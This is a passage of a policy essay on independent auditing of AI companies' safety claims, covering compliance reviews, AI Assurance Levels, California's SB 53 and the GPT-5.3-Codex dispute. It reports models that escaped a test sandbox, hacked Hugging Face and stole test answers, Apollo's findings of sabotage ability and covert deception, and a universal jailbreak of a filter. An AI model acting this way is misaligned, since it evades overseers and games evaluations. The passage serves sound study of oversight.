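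Fortune's *Toshiba just lost its CEO to a huge accounting scandal* (2015) quotes a summary of the report that describes employees as "pressured into inappropriate accounting by postponing loss reports" or by moving costs into later years. The committee found that the chief executive, Hisao Tanaka, and his predecessor both knew about the overstatement, and Tanaka resigned. Toshiba later cut its reported pretax income for April 2008 to December 2014 by 224.8 billion yen. The investigators' figure used a different measure of profit, so the gap between the two does not mean that they missed something.

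*Toshiba Accounting Scandal Highlights Issues in Corporate Governance* calls Toshiba a leader in adopting formal structures for overseeing managers. Those structures failed because employees felt unable to challenge their superiors. The pressure Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic was much milder, but in both cases the people making a judgement knew which answer their company needed.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

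Toshiba paid its outside auditors throughout those years, as other listed companies do. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to check less carefully. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules barred a plant from keeping the same auditor for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify dishonest auditors. Even so, the regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

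The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the others under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
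| Who rechecked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which remeasured a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the rechecks |

An honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Under the old system, auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that they skipped some.

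Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges remeasure pollution at some plants under the old system. The colleges' readings showed that auditors there had falsely reported plants as within the legal limit 29% of the time. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system falsely reported plants as within the limit 23 percentage points less often, a fall of about 80%.

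Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so it seems unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, pollution was lower at plants in the new system by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). The dirtiest plants had cut their emissions most. These plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

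The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and make up the numbers as before. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Still, the experiment is a good reason to ask who selects an AI company's auditors. Anthropic's policy, for example, lets the company select the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. AI companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the reviewers. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. Rechecking might be easier, because a second team could run the same tests on exactly the same model if the company had saved the model and the test settings, whereas a factory's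 emissions change from day to day. But truthful reports might change little unless someone acted on them, as Gujarat's regulator did.

In 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused the startup Delve of fraud. Delve sold software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other compliance certificates. DeepDelver's *Delve* alleged that the company had given customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and had sent those customers to audit firms that approved the reports without real checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that had relied on the certificates might be legally liable if the certificates were flawed.

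Delve disputed the accusation and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributed the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. The article also reports that several customers announced they were moving to Delve's competitors. Templates could well explain identical descriptions of controls, but not identical test results from companies with different systems or minutes of a meeting that nobody attended. The accusation alone doesn't establish that such results or minutes existed, and customers may leave a company because of bad publicity even if it did nothing wrong.

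Anyone who receives such a certificate can reasonably ask which firm did the testing, who chose and paid that firm, and whether it collected any of its own evidence. A SOC 2 report covers only the systems and controls it describes, so an AI company might hold a genuine one even though nobody has tested its model-weight security.

### What carries over to safety measures

Accountants can measure most errors in a common unit, money. If an auditor finds that a company has overstated its sales by 2 million and left out 1 million of costs, the auditor can add the two and compare the total with the year's profit. A safety auditor might find three releases without a review and a data centre where one person acting alone could copy the weights. These findings have no common unit, so the auditor would have to describe each one and explain how serious it was.

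Auditors of financial controls already do something like this. Under the PCAOB standard, they judge a weakness by what it could allow to happen, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, and they don't have to express the risk as a percentage. They also can't call a company's controls effective if they find one material weakness, however good the other controls are. This rule would suit the security of model weights, where an average across ten data centres could hide the fact that one is unsecured.

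The lack of settled standards is a bigger obstacle. Accountants may disagree about an estimate, but they share rules for what counts as revenue. AI companies mostly write their own criteria, and some are too vague to audit. An auditor could easily have compared Grok Code Fast 1's dishonesty rate with xAI's limit, but would struggle to check xAI's claim that its security was "sufficient to prevent" theft, because there is no agreed test of what is sufficient.

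Sustainability reporting shows that assurance is possible without a common unit. The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000, General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* covers any sustainability topic and works with several reporting frameworks. But a practitioner needs suitable criteria before starting. For AI safety, somebody would first have to define terms such as "review" and "release", preferably not the companies alone.

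Financial auditors also get a lot of help from outsiders. A sale usually leaves a record with the customer and the bank, and an auditor can write to both. But a safety review may leave no record outside the company. An auditor should use any outside records that do exist. For example, external testers can confirm when they received a model, and bounty participants can confirm what they submitted.

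These differences matter more for some claims than for others:

| Claim | What an auditor with full access could conclude |
|---|---|
| "We completed a safety review before every release" | Reasonable assurance, once there is a definition of "review" and "release" |
| "Two people must approve any access to the weights" | Reasonable assurance, for a stated period and list of sites |
| "Our automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons" | Reasonable assurance on the count, if there was a clear rule for picking the winner, but none on whether the questions were hard enough |
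| "Our security is sufficient to stop a criminal group" | Assurance that particular controls operated, but not that they were sufficient |
| "We will finish by July 2027" | Assurance that a plan exists and fits the company's records, but not that the company will finish |

A company could therefore get an accurate, favourable opinion on its access rule, then overstate what the opinion covers by citing it as proof that criminals can't steal its models.

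## Audits with inside access and laws against false statements

Many disputes over AI companies' safety claims depend on facts that the companies probably have on file. For example, OpenAI presumably knows which of its teams used which chips, but outsiders arguing about its 20% pledge have had to rely on anonymous sources. The table lists five questions that public evidence has not settled, along with the records that an auditor with inside access could request.

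| Open question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| How much computing power did OpenAI's Superalignment team get? | Logs of how the company divided up its chips |
| Did xAI consider its 50% limit on dishonesty before it released Grok Code Fast 1? | Messages and minutes from the release decision |
| Had Google tested the version of Deep Think that subscribers first used? | Dated test logs, and a statistical comparison of the tested and released models |
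| Do xAI's employees use its anonymous reporting channel? | The log of reports and replies |
| Did Anthropic score its 24 red-teaming comparisons fairly? | The winning and losing attacks, and the rule for choosing between them |

An auditor can also interview staff, who sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. But they may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because a delayed release would cost everyone in the company money.

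### Compliance reviews

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) work out how an outside firm could check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which they call a compliance review. An adequacy review would address the harder question of whether following the framework would keep the risks acceptable.

No single kind of firm has all the skills for a compliance review. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) are experienced at checking compliance and protecting confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, know the technology but had no experience of compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues also consider consulting firms, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors, and suggest that an accounting firm could bring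 in one of the model testers.

The conclusions a reviewer can draw depend on what the company lets them see. For example, a company may require a safety committee to approve every release. An organisation chart shows that the committee exists, and approval emails show that it signed off particular releases. The reviewer can sit in on a meeting to find out whether the members discuss the evidence. System logs show whether any model went live before it was approved.

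Many commitments are too vague to check directly, so the company or a firm it hires may first have to translate them into controls, specific actions that a reviewer can mark as done or not done. In one example from the paper, the aim is to keep a "safety case", a company's structured argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection. Using controls makes the review more precise, but a company that writes its own can choose ones that are easy to meet.

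Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of the whole process, which companies can mix.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and a model-testing firm | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Documents about how the company intends to govern itself, and interviews with executives | Also internal procedures, reports and staff interviews | Also day-to-day messages, system logs and the reviewer's own tests |
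| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to any work | It delays some work until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some work until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

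A company that chose the minimalist version could truthfully announce that a Big Four firm had reviewed its compliance. The firm would have seen little beyond board minutes, organisation charts and signed statements from managers. It could confirm that the company had made rules and assigned responsibility for them, but would have almost no evidence that anyone followed them. The company could also keep the result to itself. Homewood and colleagues think that leading companies could manage either of the two cheaper versions for a first review, but the two differ greatly in how well they could check completion claims.

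Companies have a fair reason to limit access, because a reviewer could misuse what they learn. The paper describes how an Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a review of cloud security and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. A company can reduce this risk by logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a room on its own premises.

### AI Assurance Levels

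*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader check. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims, judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice, and examine both its public models and those that only staff use. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. It also estimates costs, but these estimates are very uncertain.

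| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Queries to the model with safety filters on and off, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, anything the company hides on purpose |
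| AAL-2 | Several months, $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, decision records, records of computing use, details of past incidents | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
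| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They recommend AAL-1 mainly because it matches the best existing practice, so companies can do it now. It also gives outsiders more evidence than a company's assessment of itself. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with current technology.

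AAL-1 is a low minimum for checking completion claims. The auditor takes most of what the company says at face value and can't detect when staff do something different from what the company's documents describe, which is often how completion is overstated. An AAL-1 auditor might read a checklist with every test ticked. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the tests and check that the audited model was the one customers were using. The researchers acknowledge that in some fields AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit.

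They also want findings to expire automatically when a model or its safeguards change enough to undermine them. Otherwise a company could keep citing an accurate audit of a system it no longer runs.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so there is reason for some caution about its recommendation that companies commission more of them. But the paper's list of what each level would miss is unusually frank, given that some contributors' employers could sell these audits.

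### What outside testers had checked by 2026

Progress on inside access so far consists mostly of promises and pilots. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, and OpenAI to outside audits of its security controls. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) credited Anthropic for its "commitments for third-party audits", but found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". Brundage and colleagues describe a pilot in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tried out secure hardware that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests. The pilot covered only small systems that customers were not using. Anthropic's promised proposal on evaluators inside AI companies is not due until mid-December.

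An outside review of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports could test the company's reasoning or its implementation. A reviewer who reads the report and judges whether its conclusions follow is testing the reasoning. To test implementation, the reviewer would have to check facts beyond the report, such as whether the monitoring it describes was switched on. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, instead separates "confirmation", in which outsiders examine how a developer did its own assessment, from "robustness" work, in which they test the developer's safety claims by other methods. An earlier Forum report (2025) covers its members' use of outside assessors but leaves out checks of compliance with regulations.

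Outside tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, show how much a published assessment can leave unchecked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) summarises work by four organisations.

| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, a security company | Hacking skills of a near-final version | 86% success on simulated network attacks, but none of the challenges solved in a more realistic set |
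| Apollo Research | Sabotage and deception by a near-final version | Strong ability to sabotage AI research when told to, and a low but non-zero rate of covert deception |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US government) | Hacking skills | The model kept making progress on hard tasks for tens of hours |
| UK AI Security Institute (British government) | A filter that blocks harmful hacking requests | A universal jailbreak, after about 10 hours of work |

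Only the British test, as OpenAI describes it, checked whether a safeguard worked. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets many different forbidden requests past a filter. With up to 200 tries at each request, it succeeded on 77.8% of a set OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's own testers had spent 1,375 hours and found six complete universal jailbreaks, or about one for every 229 hours. OpenAI took this as evidence that bypassing the filter required "a high level of effort". The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted a jailbreak as complete only if it worked on all six of its examples, and its testers used earlier models. But the British result suggests that a skilled team could get through much faster than OpenAI's average.

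OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that weakened its case. It argued that the remaining risk was acceptable because it also monitored accounts and could ban users who got past the filter. Its card is a public summary of an internal report and omits details that might help attackers. OpenAI also did not say in the card whether it had paid Irregular or Apollo. It described no outside check of the safeguards meant to stop the model itself from working against OpenAI, and those safeguards soon became the subject of a public dispute.

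### What California's law forbids

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates some statements about safety frameworks. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage.

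Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing these risks. The law also comes close to banning overstated completion, because it prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about whether the developer has put that framework into practice or is following it.

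The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions have to hold, so a sincere but careless claim might still break the law. The exemption covers only statements, so it doesn't protect a company that fails to follow its framework, even if the company meant well.

| What the company does | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
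| Says it has applied a safeguard that its framework requires, when it has not | Possibly two violations, one for the failure and one for the statement |
| Makes a claim that nobody outside can confirm | No violation on that ground alone |
| Openly removes a safeguard from its framework | Lawful, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
| Misses a goal that appears only in a voluntary policy | No breach of the duty to follow its framework |
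| Falsely says it has met that voluntary goal | Possibly a violation, because the law also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk |

The last row matters for documents like Anthropic's safety roadmap. Anthropic is allowed to miss its goal of finding jailbreaks against its biological weapons filters, but on a plain reading, the law prohibits it from lying about having met that goal.

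A company may redact parts of the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions. The section doesn't require an audit. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved with each new model, but it could comply by reporting that they did very little.

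Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and under section 22757.15 of the same code only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. Gallagher considers this too little to deter companies of this size, and notes that Anthropic was reportedly nearing $20 billion in annualised revenue in early 2026. At that rate, it would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. However, a court could find several violations, and the loss of trust after a finding that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt it much more than the penalty.

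New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and Illinois has passed a frontier AI law. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, the European Union's AI Act has required frontier developers to adopt such a framework since August 2025. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept obligations much like those in California and New York. A draft of the code also recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their frameworks. The state laws may not last, since the White House recommended in March 2026 that federal law override them. It proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks in their place.

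### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for safety. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out and chose to be cautious. It wrote in the introduction to the system card that it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards".

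OpenAI went on to describe safeguards mostly against people misusing the model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement listed safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities and enforcement against abusers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, adds that the company would send high-risk requests to a less capable model.

The framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 because it did not appear to have these safeguards in place before the release.

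OpenAI had written deep in the system card that it had recently realised its framework was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal use of a High model required these safeguards. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

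Critics objected to both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed it or updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can write almost any plan and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

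The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The same card reports that US government testers saw the model keep finding new results after tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that the hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of Irregular's realistic multi-stage scenarios, and in Irregular's other tests it often gave up or asked for hints. OpenAI could reasonably doubt that the model had reached a dangerous level of autonomy, but it had much less basis for ruling that out. It had been more cautious about hacking, where it assumed the model had High ability because it could not rule that out.

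OpenAI had some protection against misalignment. It had monitored its staff's use of its coding models for five months, and it saw little sign that GPT-5.3-Codex would work against the company. But the monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could not prevent harm in the way a formal safety case for internal use would require.

OpenAI's statement that it was "activating the associated safeguards" therefore overstated completion if the High rating required safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. If the rating required only the misuse safeguards, the statement was accurate about what OpenAI had put in place, although the British jailbreak shows that one of them was weak. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation on the day of the release, which would help it argue that it spoke in good faith, but would not help against the other charge,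 that it failed to comply with its framework.

An auditor could have settled part of this from OpenAI's internal records. If emails from 2025 showed staff already applying the autonomy condition, OpenAI's account would be convincing. If the condition first appeared after someone noticed that the safeguards weren't ready, OpenAI would look more like it had changed the goal to fit the result. An AAL-1 auditor would probably have accepted OpenAI's explanation, but an AAL-2 auditor could have asked for the decision records.

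### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger model that it had not yet released had both broken out of a locked-down test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days.

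The attack weakens OpenAI's defence for the later models that carried it out, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and days of independent hacking seem to meet its autonomy condition, so the misalignment safeguards should have been in place even on OpenAI's own reading of the framework. Johnston asked where they were. OpenAI told Nolan that it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

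Some experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest risk level. According to Nolan, OpenAI had promised that at that level it would "halt further development" until it had "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards. Read literally, this promise would let OpenAI resume work once it had written down what the safeguards should be, even if it had not yet put them in place. Johnston thought the models had plainly crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that its wording left room for dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough.

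The following month, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. Waiting for working controls is stricter than waiting for a specification, but "some internal work" may be narrower than all further development. To judge whether OpenAI kept its promise, a checker would need a list of the work it paused and the work it continued.

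OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet tougher security standards. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary and might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that could not afford them.

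In February, the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. After July it opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena lets the state demand internal records that the Midas Project could only request.

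California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) says the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

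These are allegations, and the announcement describes the case as being about cybersecurity incidents rather than the February release. By early December 2026, no court or regulator was publicly known to have ruled on whether OpenAI broke SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, so both the claim that it did and OpenAI's claim that it complied remain unverified.

### Whether audits against weak rules are worth having

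Gallagher argues that an audit confirming that Anthropic follows every rule in its Frontier Compliance Framework would prove very little. Anthropic uses this document to comply with SB 53 and published it just before the law took effect. By Gallagher's account, the framework defines levels of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them, so the company would almost certainly pass. Anthropic's more detailed commitments are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

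Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns against these companies' conduct, and Anthropic might describe its compliance document more generously. But the objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds and choose its own safeguards, then penalises it for falling short of them, so any company's lawyers would notice that a vaguer framework is safer to sign. Keeping two documents has some merit, because a company that risked a penalty for every missed goal would probably set fewer and easier ones. But an audit of the legal document leaves the ambitious promises unchecked, and readers may assume that the audit covered both.

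Even so, an audit can catch a company that breaks a weak rule. xAI set a lenient limit on dishonesty and still released a model that exceeded it. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors compare companies with good industry practice, so that a company could not get a clean report merely by promising little.

Some people think the flexibility is a strength. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, has argued that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. A law passed in 2024 might have required a test that every model now passes. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to letting each company write its own. American accounting takes a third approach, in which an expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules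 under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a comparable system for AI, though no such institution exists yet. The government would decide what results it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

Ball's argument is strongest when applied to the content of the rules, such as which tests to run and what score is too dangerous, and much weaker as a defence of rules that nobody can check. A law could let companies choose their own thresholds but require them to state each one precisely enough for an auditor to tell whether a model had crossed it. Under such a law, OpenAI could have kept its autonomy condition but would have had to name the test and the score before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready for release.
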